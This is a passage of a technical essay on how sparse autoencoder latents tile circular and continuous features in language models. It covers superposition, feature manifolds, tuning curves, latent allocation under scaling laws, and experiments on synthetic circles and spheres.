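# Groups of sparse autoencoder latents that tile continuous and circular variables

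## Sparse dictionaries and continuous quantities

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as the sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary learned during training. People who study how trained networks work adopted SAEs because many dictionary entries, usually called *latents*, have a plain meaning. For example, one responds to Arabic script and another to DNA sequences.

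Much of what a model has to track varies continuously, such as temperature, colour, the year and the position in a line of text, or repeats in a cycle, such as the day of the week. SAEs tend to cover such a quantity with a group of latents, each of which responds to one range of its values. The model may represent a single continuous variable that the dictionary has divided up, or it may represent several similar concepts, each with its own latent.

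### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so we can ask which directions in that space are meaningful.

The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states it as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of associated vectors. In the one-dimensional form of the hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the weight on that direction gives the concept's strength. A token in a Spanish article about football would then have an activation vector close to a multiple of a "Spanish" direction plus a multiple of a "football" direction, plus terms for any other concepts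 that apply.

Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, and language models appear to distinguish far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis accounts for this by supposing that the directions are only nearly perpendicular. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write it as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

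where the sum has many more terms than x has dimensions, and the dot product of any two of the unit vectors v stays within some small δ of zero. Anyone who reads one concept off the vector therefore picks up a little noise from every other active concept. The scheme survives because concepts are sparse. On any one token almost all the weights f are zero, and the noise from the few that remain stays tolerable.

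Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), noticed that an earlier statement of the linear representation hypothesis, which he had helped to write, treated two claims as one. The first is that concepts are one-dimensional, and the second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that two concepts combine when their vectors add and a concept grows more intense as its vector grows longer. Olah thinks the second claim matters much more, and it allows a concept to fill a plane instead of a line. Engels and colleagues similarly keep the sum but don't require each term to be one-dimensional.

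### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown directions, one can try to recover the directions by learning a dictionary that rebuilds many such vectors from few entries each. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a one-layer language model. The encoder of their SAE turns an activation vector x into one number per latent, the latent's activation:

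z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction, a vector d of length one, and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activation vectors (8 billion in this case):

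‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, and λ sets its weight. Ideally, the penalty would apply to L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. A TopK SAE instead limits L0 directly by keeping only the k largest activations on each input and setting the rest to zero, so L0 never exceeds k. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of both kinds on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They used dictionaries with expansion factors of 8 and 16 (the ratio of latents to dimensions in the activation vector) and sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256.

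Continuous quantities are awkward to represent under these equations because each latent has one fixed decoder direction and can only add a scaled copy of that vector to the reconstruction. ReLU also rules out negative activations, so the scale can't be negative. An SAE therefore has to approximate any curve in the activations with straight pieces, and nothing in the loss rewards it for keeping the pieces of one curve together.

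### Feature manifolds

For the day of the week, a straight line is a poor fit, because it would put Sunday as far as possible from Monday. A circle does better. Let θ be an angle that runs round once a week, and let v₁ and v₂ be two perpendicular directions in activation space. The model could then represent each moment of the week by

cos θ · v₁ + sin θ · v₂

which is the point (cos θ, sin θ) in the plane of v₁ and v₂. Engels and colleagues found weekdays in a ring of this sort inside GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

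The ring is an example of a *feature manifold*, a curve or surface in activation space on which a model represents the values of one quantity. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because an angle is enough to specify a point, and an embedding dimension of two, because it fits in a plane but not on a line. A helix has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of three. The surface of a sphere has an intrinsic dimension of two and an embedding dimension of three.

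The embedding dimension can be much larger than the intrinsic one. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel vectors, and the simplest embedding may not separate them as sharply as the model's computation requires. Olah, in the same Anthropic notes, suspects that models therefore embed manifolds in more complicated ways than their topology suggests. If he is right, plotting the few largest directions of variation and dismissing the rest as noise may discard part of the geometry.

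Bhalla and colleagues extend the superposition hypothesis to manifolds. In their model, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds active on that token. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the one-dimensional hypothesis. They treat this model as a working assumption and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. They describe their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", since activations may not meet the strict geometric definition.

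### Tiling and tuning curves

Suppose an SAE has seven latents for the weekday circle, with decoder directions a seventh of a turn apart, or about 51 degrees. Suppose too that each latent fires whenever the activation vector lies within 51 degrees of its own direction. If φ is the angle of Tuesday, the Tuesday latent could have the activation

ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − 0.62)

because 0.62 is roughly the cosine of 51 degrees. On a plain "Tuesday" this latent fires at 0.38 and the other six are silent. Now take a moment halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The Tuesday latent drops to 0.28, the Wednesday latent rises to 0.28, and the other five stay at zero. The two equal contributions add up to a vector that points midway between the two days. The pair of activations carries a value for which the dictionary has no entry.

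This is an example of *tiling*, in which many latents cover a manifold and each fires on a limited region of it. A latent's *tuning curve* is its activation plotted against the value of the quantity, and its receptive field is the range where it fires. In the example, every tuning curve is a bump about 103 degrees wide, and any point between two neighboring days of the seven lies under two bumps.

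If the receptive fields are half as wide, neighbouring bumps meet at the midpoint without overlapping, so the moment midway between Tuesday and Wednesday activates no latent and is missing from the reconstruction. If the width stays the same but only one latent can be active at a time, as in a TopK SAE with k = 1, the Tuesday latent is on right up to the midpoint and the Wednesday latent takes over immediately after it. The activation vectors still move smoothly round a circle, but a list of the active latents looks like a record of seven unconnected things. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling with barely overlapping regions *shattering*. They distinguish it from *dilution*, in which many partly redundant latents fire at each point, and from *capture*, in which a small fixed set of latents represents the whole manifold.

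### Brains, curve detectors and the first speculation

Neuroscientists used this vocabulary long before SAEs existed. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of a room, and many such cells together cover the floor. Cells in the primary visual cortex, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made famous, prefer edges at a particular orientation. Working out the rat's location or the edge's tilt requires reading the whole population of cells. Artificial networks can develop similar tuning. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* notes that the first-layer units of trained image classifiers are often selective for orientation, as cells in the visual cortex are, although nothing in the training constrains them to match biology. Interpretability researchers have also borrowed tuning curves, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a study of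 a family of neurons in an image network, describes as a standard neuroscience method that had proved very helpful for studying artificial neurons.

The best-known case in an artificial network predates the use of SAEs on language models. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons that respond to curved lines in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They measured each neuron's response across orientations and drew artificial curves to test orientation and curvature separately. Each neuron had a bell-shaped response around a preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing another started. For the neuron they examined most closely, the input to the ReLU was near zero for some curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation and strongly negative for curves further off. This implies that the neuron responds to a range of orientations roughly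 90 degrees wide, and ten ranges of that width must overlap within a full turn. The neurons covered orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later found SAE latents that respond to curves in gaps between the neurons.

It is not obvious why a network would do this. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Josh Batson pointed out that one neuron could have carried the angle, or two neurons its sine and cosine. They set up a toy problem with many input features spaced evenly around a circle, where each data point has a random angle and activates every feature close to it. They varied the length scale that determines what counts as close and looked at how a small network embedded the features. They described the outcome as "emergent discretization" and suggested that this might be what people mean by features. They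 called the results very preliminary, and had seen hints that the discretization at the smallest length scale was a failure of optimisation.

InceptionV1's curve neurons are part of the network, so the network itself does the tiling. SAE latents are learned by a separate model trained on the network's activations, so when a group of them tiles a circle, the slices may follow divisions that the network makes, or they may be a by-product of the sparsity penalty. The tuning curves could look alike in both cases.

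Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same 512-neuron layer and found that one latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several in a larger one, which they named feature splitting. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64 (a way of writing binary data in letters and digits), a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. They had previously pictured features as discrete, one-dimensional and spread out roughly evenly, which did not fit the tight clusters they now saw. They suggested, among other explanations, that some features might be higher-dimensional "feature manifolds". They added that some manifolds would have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and that this might be why the splitting continued. A circle is one example, since it can be divided into any number of arcs and no number is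 more correct than another.

### One variable or several concepts

The base64 latents are subtypes and do not look like slices of a continuous variable. Of the three in the middle-sized dictionary, one fires mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text, and these categories have no obvious midpoint. By contrast, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, the interpretability company Goodfire's companion to the paper by Bhalla and colleagues, shows two latents that fire at opposite ends of a single temperature manifold. One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other has a label about extreme heat and its effects. Someone who came across them separately would classify them as two topics, so labels are a poor guide to whether latents divide up a continuous variable.

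Engels and colleagues formally define a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it either into statistically independent parts or into a mixture of parts that never occur together. Their suggested examples are latitude and longitude for the first case and the breed of a dog for the second. A circle cannot be split in either way, because its coordinates depend on each other (their squares must sum to one) and no straight line contains more than two of its points. Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace them with numerical scores.

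A feature can be irreducible without being continuous. Seven tight clusters evenly spaced around a ring, with nothing in the gaps, could still score well on tests of irreducibility, because their coordinates depend on each other and no line passes near more than a few of them. Engels and colleagues therefore treat the continuity of the weekday representation as a separate question. Anthropic suggested in its 2024 notes that any multi-dimensional feature can probably also count as a collection of one-dimensional ones. On that view, continuity makes the manifold the more natural description, and the evidence for continuity has to come from several signs together, each of which can mislead.

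Order is the easiest property to check. Slices of one variable should fall in a sequence, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, whereas the base64 subtypes have no natural order. The seven clumps would also be in order, though, so order shows that the model has arranged the values but not whether anything lies between them.

Intermediate values can help test whether a model represents a variable continuously. Olah gives the example of "midnight on Tuesday". If a model represents it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. The test needs inputs that express such values, which are common in text for temperature but fairly rare for weekdays.

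Overlapping activity is harder to interpret. Under smooth tiling, neighbouring latents fire together near their shared boundary, while distant ones do not. But enforcing sparsity may suppress this overlap, as in the k = 1 example, so its absence is only weak evidence against tiling. Overlap can also occur without tiling, because latents for separate concepts fire together when those concepts often appear in the same texts.

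The strongest evidence would be that later layers causally use the shared coordinate. If they compute with the angle, moving an activation vector along the circle from Monday to Wednesday should make the model behave as if the day were Tuesday partway through. A gradual change in the output would be weaker evidence, because network layers are continuous functions and usually turn gradual input changes into gradual output changes, whether or not the points in between represent anything.

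## Theory: why one quantity takes up many latents

When an SAE has seven latents on a ring of weekdays, one question is why the language model arranged the days on a ring, when it could have given each day a direction unrelated to the others. Another is why the SAE uses so many latents for a shape that fits in a plane. Explaining the ring does not answer the second question, because an SAE trained on any data that lie on a curve would have the same loss function, whatever put the data there.

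### Why a model would place values on a curve

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For example, the dates of the year form a circle of 365 values, with distance measured the short way round, and a concept that is only ever present or absent is a set with a single member. The paper's main assumption is that values correspond one to one and continuously with directions in activation space. If the set of values is also compact (roughly, closed and bounded), the representation must have the same topology as the quantity, so a cyclic quantity is represented by a loop and a range of years by an unbroken curve.

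They add an assumption about distance, which applies only to nearby values. The cosine similarity of two representations is a smooth function g of the squared distance between the values, and it falls as that distance grows. What they prove from this takes only a few steps to see. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity s lie a squared distance of 2 − 2s apart. Since g(0) = 1, values a small distance d apart have s ≈ 1 + g′(0)d², and their representations therefore lie about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. Adding up many small steps along a path gives

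length in activation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the quantity

On the weekday circle, two moments d days apart have cosine similarity cos(2πd/7), and the constant relating arc length to time is 2π/7, or about 0.90 per day. The arc from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 long, but the straight line between them is only 1.95 long, so distances must be measured along the manifold to match the quantity.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colour names and dates, using a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were almost perfectly ordered along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them did not match the calendar because recent years lay too far apart. When the researchers replaced each year by log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation between the two sets of distances reached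 0.99. Dates reached 0.97 with no such adjustment, and colours gave weaker support. I put less weight on the figure for years than on the one for dates, because the researchers introduced the logarithm after calendar distances had failed to fit. The GPT-2 activations had also passed through an SAE, so the curve for years is the one that the SAE's latents reconstruct.

If the logarithmic scale is right, 1999 takes up about six times as much of the curve as 1900 (119/20, author's arithmetic). Latents spaced evenly along the curve would then have receptive fields that span about six times as many years around 1900 as around 1999.

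The same paper suggests why such curves bend into more dimensions than their topology needs. Later layers read activations largely through linear projections. A projection can recover a value z from a simple arc, but not z² or z³. Winding the curve through p + 2 dimensions is enough to let a projection recover every polynomial in z up to order p. The paper offers this as a working hypothesis about what would be useful to a model, which does not explain how training produces the shape.

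*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives such an account for a simpler kind of model. Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word, using only how often pairs of words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of the learned vectors are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix M whose entries are close to log(Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)), where Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur together.

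Their central assumption is translation symmetry. The ratio Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ depends only on how far apart i and j are, so January and March attract each other as strongly as June and August. If the words are also evenly spaced round a cycle, every row of M is the row above it shifted by one place. Sines and cosines are the eigenvectors of any matrix of that form. A word at position x, where x runs from −1 to 1 once round the cycle, therefore gets the coordinates

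a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

In the text that Karkada and colleagues examined, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time, with length scale σ, so aₙ² is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²) and shrinks as n grows. The leading pair of coordinates traces a circle, and the smaller pairs bend it out of its plane, producing ripples like those in the character-counting curve discussed later. Historical years do not wrap around, so a similar calculation gives an open curve. The proofs also require an embedding with at least as many dimensions as the rank of M.

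In one experiment, they deleted every month–month entry from a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words of Wikipedia. The 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months round a circle in the right order (excluding "May", which is ambiguous). They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". In their model of this effect, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

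The basic theorem implies that twelve separate month words with the right pairwise statistics end up on a ring even if nothing lies between them, so a ring of twelve points is poor evidence that a model represents the values in between. The seasonal words are better evidence of continuity, because each has its own place in the year and many should fall between the months. But the theoretical model that explains their effect already assumes that time of year is continuous.

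The proofs cover word embeddings, where "May" has the same vector in every sentence. Karkada and colleagues find that the predicted shapes match those in large language models well, but they have no theory of how context affects these shapes. In one of their examples, a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and the ring of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

### The cost of coding a circle

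Suppose the model's activations lie on a circle of radius one, and an SAE has n latents whose decoder directions are unit vectors evenly spaced in the circle's plane. Latent activations cannot be negative, so two latents can reach only the points in the wedge between their decoder directions. Covering the full circle therefore takes at least three latents. More latents help only if they make the code sparser or more accurate.

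Let Δ = 2π/n be the angle between neighbouring directions, and take a point at angle φ from one of them, on the way to the next. Those two latents rebuild the point exactly if their activations are

sin(Δ − φ)/sin Δ and sin φ/sin Δ

The sum of the activations, which is their L1 norm, is cos(φ − Δ/2)/cos(Δ/2). It equals one when the point lies on a decoder direction and rises to 1/cos(π/n) midway between two adjacent directions. Its average around the circle is tan(π/n)/(π/n).

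The alternative is to let only the nearest latent fire. For a point at angle ψ from that latent, the best activation is cos ψ, which leaves a squared error of sin²ψ. The average error is ½ − n sin(2π/n)/(4π). The results for three dictionary sizes are below (author's arithmetic).

| Latents on the circle | Mean L1, two nearest latents, exact | Mean squared error, nearest latent only |
|---|---|---|
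| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

Going from four latents to eight cuts the L1 norm of an exact code by 17 per cent, and going from eight to 24 cuts it by a further 5 per cent, but no number of latents can bring it below one. Adding latents doesn't reduce L0, because an exact code keeps two latents active at almost every point. Dropping the weaker one brings L0 from 2 to 1 and adds a squared reconstruction error that falls roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of latents. With 24 latents, this added error is only 0.006, for a vector with a squared length of one.

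L1 and L0 penalties therefore lead to different kinds of tiling (again author's arithmetic). Under an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount μ for each active latent, a second latent is worth using only where sin²ψ exceeds μ. No point is further than π/n from a latent, so once n is large enough (14 latents for μ = 0.05), the second latent never fires and the ideal code is completely shattered. Under an L1 penalty with weight λ, the second latent fires once sin ψ exceeds (λ/2)tan(π/n). For a reasonably fine dictionary, that is a fraction λ/2 of the way to the midpoint, whatever the value of n, so with λ = 0.2 two latents are active together on about nine tenths of the circle. A TopK limit acts more like an L0 penalty, because a second weekday latent takes up a slot that another concept could have used. Two SAEs may thus cover the same circle even if neighbouring latents fade into one another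 in the first and exclude one another in the second.

Rotating all n directions by the same angle changes none of these averages, so on an evenly filled circle, no particular position for the boundary between two latents is better than another. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may be why SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different latents, since each run could have found a different, equally good tiling. Real text doesn't fill the circle evenly, though. If nearly all the weekday tokens sit at the seven named days, then seven latents aimed at those days give exact reconstruction with L0 and L1 both equal to one. This is the best solution, and it would also be the best for seven unrelated clusters.

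Engels and colleagues gave a more general sparsity argument that applies to any irreducible two-dimensional feature. If only two decoder directions span the feature's plane, both latents have to be active to reconstruct it, because if one could be inactive, the feature would partly be a mixture and so reducible. A sparsity penalty then penalizes both activations each time. Training is therefore likely to produce many directions in the plane, close enough together that a search for similar decoder directions will find them as a group. The circle supports this, though the gain shrinks quickly as latents are added. The argument doesn't determine how many latents to expect, because it leaves out what else those latents could represent. Modell and colleagues cite it in support of their conjecture that the sparsity penalty leads an SAE to learn decoder directions that trace the manifold, and that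 this causes much of the feature splitting that people observe.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that when a dictionary is wide enough, every ray of data, meaning all the positive multiples of one direction, gets its own latent. The proof applies to codes that exactly minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Dorrell rewrites the problem in terms of how similar the codes of different data points are. For N data points, the rewritten problem becomes convex once the dictionary has N(N + 1)/2 latents, so every local optimum is also global. Each point on a circle lies on a different ray, so a wider dictionary keeps dividing the circle more finely until each data point on it has its own latent. Dorrell calls such widths unrealistic. A million data points would need about 500 billion latents.

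He also shows that two latents pointing in nearly the same direction are unstable if they are never off together, because merging them increases the loss only slightly. This should not prevent neighbouring weekday latents from tiling, since both are off on every token that has nothing to do with weekdays.

Dorrell shows that the L1 objective splits a broad concept such as base64 into subtypes whether or not the network also represents the broad concept. The objective splits both circles and families of discrete concepts, so a latent splitting as the dictionary grows is only weak evidence of a manifold.

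### What a one-layer encoder can reach

All these results concern the best possible codes. The one-layer encoder of a standard SAE may not produce either code in the table.

For an exact code, a latent's activation should fall almost linearly from its peak to zero at the next decoder direction, reaching about half its peak at the midpoint. On a circle, a ReLU encoder instead produces the top of a cosine wave, which is too round. In the weekday example from the previous section, the Tuesday latent still had about three quarters of its peak activation at the midpoint. The reconstruction therefore has length 0.38 on each day and 0.50 between days, and no single rescaling of the activations can correct both. Widening each bump by a quarter, to 64 degrees on either side, keeps the length between 0.80 and 0.84, which a single rescaling can bring close to one, but Monday's and Wednesday's latents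 then also fire on a plain Tuesday (author's arithmetic). A ReLU encoder's latents may therefore overlap more than those of the ideal code simply because of the shape of their activation curves. Dorrell notes that sparse-coding algorithms, which solve for the best code of each input separately, can close the gap.

Bhalla and colleagues asked when an SAE is guaranteed to capture a manifold with a small fixed set of latents. Their theorem applies to a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace that some set of k latents spans exactly. It also requires that the decoder directions be μ-incoherent, with μ below 1/(2k − 1), and that the reconstruction error be small, at most about λ. Under these conditions, an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold to a precision of order λ. They discuss the gap between this decoder and a trained encoder in an appendix.

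The condition on μ is strict. Incoherence usually means that no two decoder directions have a cosine similarity larger than μ in absolute value. For a circle, k is 2, so μ must be below a third, which puts the directions at least 70.5 degrees apart. The seven weekday latents are only 51 degrees apart, so they don't meet the condition. With non-negative activations, covering a circle centred on the origin takes at least three latents, and even three spaced 120 degrees apart don't meet it, because their cosine similarity is −½, which is above a third in absolute value. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simplest example of a circular feature. Capture may still be possible, since the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

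Bhalla and colleagues say that once a manifold has more latents than its embedding dimension, the SAE no longer has to reuse the same few and can assign different latents to different regions. The result then depends largely on how many latents each manifold gets, and in a real SAE, a manifold has to share the available latents with everything else in the data.

### Competition for latents

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, modeled this kind of competition to explain why the error of neural networks falls as a power of their size. In his model, the data form clusters of very unequal size, each a low-dimensional shape, and a network divides a limited number of degrees of freedom among them. Interpretability researchers have since adapted the model to SAEs, replacing clusters with features and degrees of freedom with latents.

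Let feature i be active on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, and let L(nᵢ) be the loss from reconstructing it, sparsity cost included, when it has nᵢ latents. The best SAE with N latents makes

p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + p₃L(n₃) + …

as small as possible, subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N. The model then assumes two power laws. Features ranked by frequency have pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), and the loss on a single feature falls as L(n) ∝ n^−β. A large α means that a few features dominate the data. A small β means that extra latents reduce the loss slowly, but that the reduction goes on for a long time.

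At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the total. The saving on feature i is proportional to pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all features gives

nᵢ = κ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

and κ is a constant that depends on N. Features so rare that this formula gives them less than one latent get none. The last feature that the SAE finds is therefore the one with nᵢ = 1, at rank κ^(1/γ), and this rank is also the number of features found, D(N).

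It remains to relate κ to N by adding up the latents. If β < α, then γ is greater than one and the sum 1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … converges, however many terms it has. N is then simply proportional to κ, and

D(N) ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The exponent is below one, so the share of latents that go to new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The loss on features already found falls as N^−β. The loss from features not yet found falls faster, so the total loss also falls as N^−β.

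If α < β, then γ is less than one and the sum grows roughly as D^(1−γ). Since κ equals D^γ, N is proportional to D^γ · D^(1−γ), which equals D. So the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, and the loss falls as N^−α.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many features, and one a hundred times as wide finds about 25 times as many. In a very wide dictionary, the most frequent feature takes up about a third of all the latents and the ten most frequent take up about 70 per cent (author's arithmetic). In a simulation of this crowded regime, an SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million features.

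The model assumes that each latent responds to only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are exactly orthogonal. These strong assumptions let the total loss split into one term per feature. But exact orthogonality conflicts with superposition, and three million orthogonal features would need at least three million dimensions. The model also gives every feature the same curve L(n), although a concept with only one direction gains nothing from a second latent.

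A low-dimensional manifold is an unlikely cause of crowding. Brill takes the approximation error on a manifold of intrinsic dimension D to fall as n^(−c/D), so β = c/D, where c is at least 2 for piecewise constant approximations and at least 4 for piecewise linear ones. The error on the circle fell as 1/n², which matches c = 2 because D is 1. With β = 2, adding latents to a circle soon reduces the error too little to be worthwhile, so weekdays alone would never take up the latents that other features need. A manifold with many intrinsic dimensions could, because its β is smaller. For example, the surface of a sphere in eight-dimensional space has D = 7, so c = 2 gives β ≈ 0.29.

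The β of 0.05 in the worked example comes from SAEs trained on synthetic hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, which the next section describes. I suspect this figure exaggerates the problem. A vector of length one adds close to one to the L1 penalty however many latents there are, so part of the measured loss is a constant floor. This floor flattens the slope of the total loss on a logarithmic plot, but it doesn't affect the allocation, which depends only on how much the next latent reduces the loss. With β = 0.29 and α still at 0.5, a tenfold wider dictionary would find about seven times as many features instead of five. SAEs trained on shapes whose intensity also varies, as it seems to in real models, stopped using additional latents early on, and in that case the excess would go to other features.

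Evidence from real SAEs supports the broader idea that geometry affects scaling. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) covers 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, across all 68 layers of the 2B and 9B versions. It finds that four measures of a layer's activation manifold predict how quickly error falls with SAE width, including variation that depth alone does not reliably explain. In the allocation model, the overall exponent equals the smaller of α and β, so we would expect a link with geometry if β were smaller. But feature frequencies may also change from layer to layer, and the paper's exponents describe whole layers, not individual manifolds.

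### How fast feature frequencies fall

Whether an SAE is crowded depends on α as much as on β, but nobody can measure α directly because that would require counting a language model's true features. The obvious substitute is how often the SAE's latents fire. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, log-log plots of latents' firing frequency against their frequency rank have slopes of −0.74 (16,000 latents) and −0.57 (32,000 latents) between ranks 100 and 10,000.

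The estimate of α ≈ 0.5 to 0.7 given with the SAE version of the model, which was drawn from these slopes, looks like a slip. The model defines frequency as pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), so if each latent stood for one feature, the slope would be −(1 + α) and α would lie between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α is below any positive β, which would put these SAEs in the regime where the number of learned features grows as fast as the number of latents. The curve must steepen at some higher rank, because frequencies that kept falling this slowly would add up to infinity. The behavior of much larger dictionaries depends on the slope at those ranks, among features too rare to appear in these two SAEs.

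Another way to estimate α is from how language models' loss falls as they grow. If networks learn features in order of frequency, the exponent of that fall should equal α. Two measurements of the exponent, with respect to the number of parameters, are 0.07 and 0.34. This estimate relies on the speculative assumption that an SAE's features correspond to the units a network learns as it grows. Brill's theory gives α = 1 for high-dimensional data, using a result from percolation theory (the study of how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters), but it assumes that natural data are arranged like such clusters at their critical point.

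The table shows how much the number of features found grows when the dictionary becomes ten times as wide, with β fixed at 0.05 (author's arithmetic).

| Basis of the estimate | α | Growth in features found |
|---|---|---|
| Latent frequencies, slope read as −(1 + α) | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10 times |
| Language-model scaling, lower figure | 0.07 | 9.6 times |
| Language-model scaling, higher figure | 0.34 | 6.1 times |
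| Latent frequencies, slope read as −α | 0.57 to 0.74 | 4.7 to 4.0 times |
| Percolation theory, Brill | 1 | 3.4 times |

Tiling also makes latent frequencies a less reliable guide, because it changes them. If a feature is divided among nᵢ latents that fire one at a time, each has a frequency of about pᵢ/nᵢ. At the best allocation, this frequency is proportional to nᵢ^β, which hardly varies when β is small. For 16,000 latents with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the latents on the most frequent feature would fire only about 1.5 times as often as the latent on the rarest feature found (author's arithmetic). The measured slope of −0.74 corresponds to a thirtyfold drop between ranks 100 and 10,000, so these two SAEs look very different from the crowded regime in its pure form. However, a real dictionary presumably also contains many one-dimensional concepts, each with a single latent and its own frequency.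 A few heavily tiled manifolds among them would be hard to see in a plot of this kind.

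## Synthetic data: dictionaries trained on known shapes

A trained one-layer encoder may learn a worse code for a circle than the best ones derived in the previous section. This is hard to check on language-model activations, because their true shapes are unknown. Several research groups have instead generated vectors from known shapes, trained SAEs on them and examined how the latents divided each shape.

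### One circle, then two

Engels and colleagues started with evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one. They trained one SAE with two latents and others with ten, using an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. With ten latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, only some of the latents fired on each point, and the offset b stayed near zero.

With two latents, the SAE had to use both on each point, and training moved the offset b away from zero. A non-negative code needs three directions to cover a circle without an offset, but only two with one. For example, if the two decoder directions are perpendicular and b is (−1, −1), the activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ are never negative and reconstruct every point exactly. Their sum averages 2, the lowest average possible for an exact code with two latents. The best exact code with ten latents averages 1.03 (author's arithmetic). The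 sparsity penalty therefore strongly favours the larger group, as Engels and colleagues had argued it would for any irreducible feature.

The offset helps only if the feature is always present. On a token unrelated to weekdays, the SAE should add nothing in the weekday plane, but with an offset of (−1, −1) it must set both activations to 1 to do that. Two latents would then fire on every token, even though most tokens have nothing to do with weekdays. In practice, sparse features like this one still need at least three directions.

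In a second experiment, Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 latents on points in ten dimensions. Each point lay, with equal probability, on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. The latents that stayed in use lined up almost exactly with one plane or the other. Spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities, separated the two sets of latents perfectly when applied to the angles between decoder directions. Decoding with one set at a time, and ignoring points on which none of that set fired, recovered both circles almost exactly.

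These data were about as easy as possible for the method. The two circles never occurred in the same vector, their planes did not overlap, and the researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters. The result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, which encouraged Engels and colleagues to try it on language models.

### Spheres of fixed and varying intensity

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) adapted Brill's allocation model to SAEs. That model depends on how quickly the loss on one feature falls as the feature gets more latents, so they measured this rate on single shapes.

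When SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents were trained on a circle, each latent fired on a shorter arc in the larger SAEs. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle held dozens of latents. These small gains are consistent with the L1 norms in the previous section, which fall from 1.27 to 1.05 to 1.01 for the three sizes.

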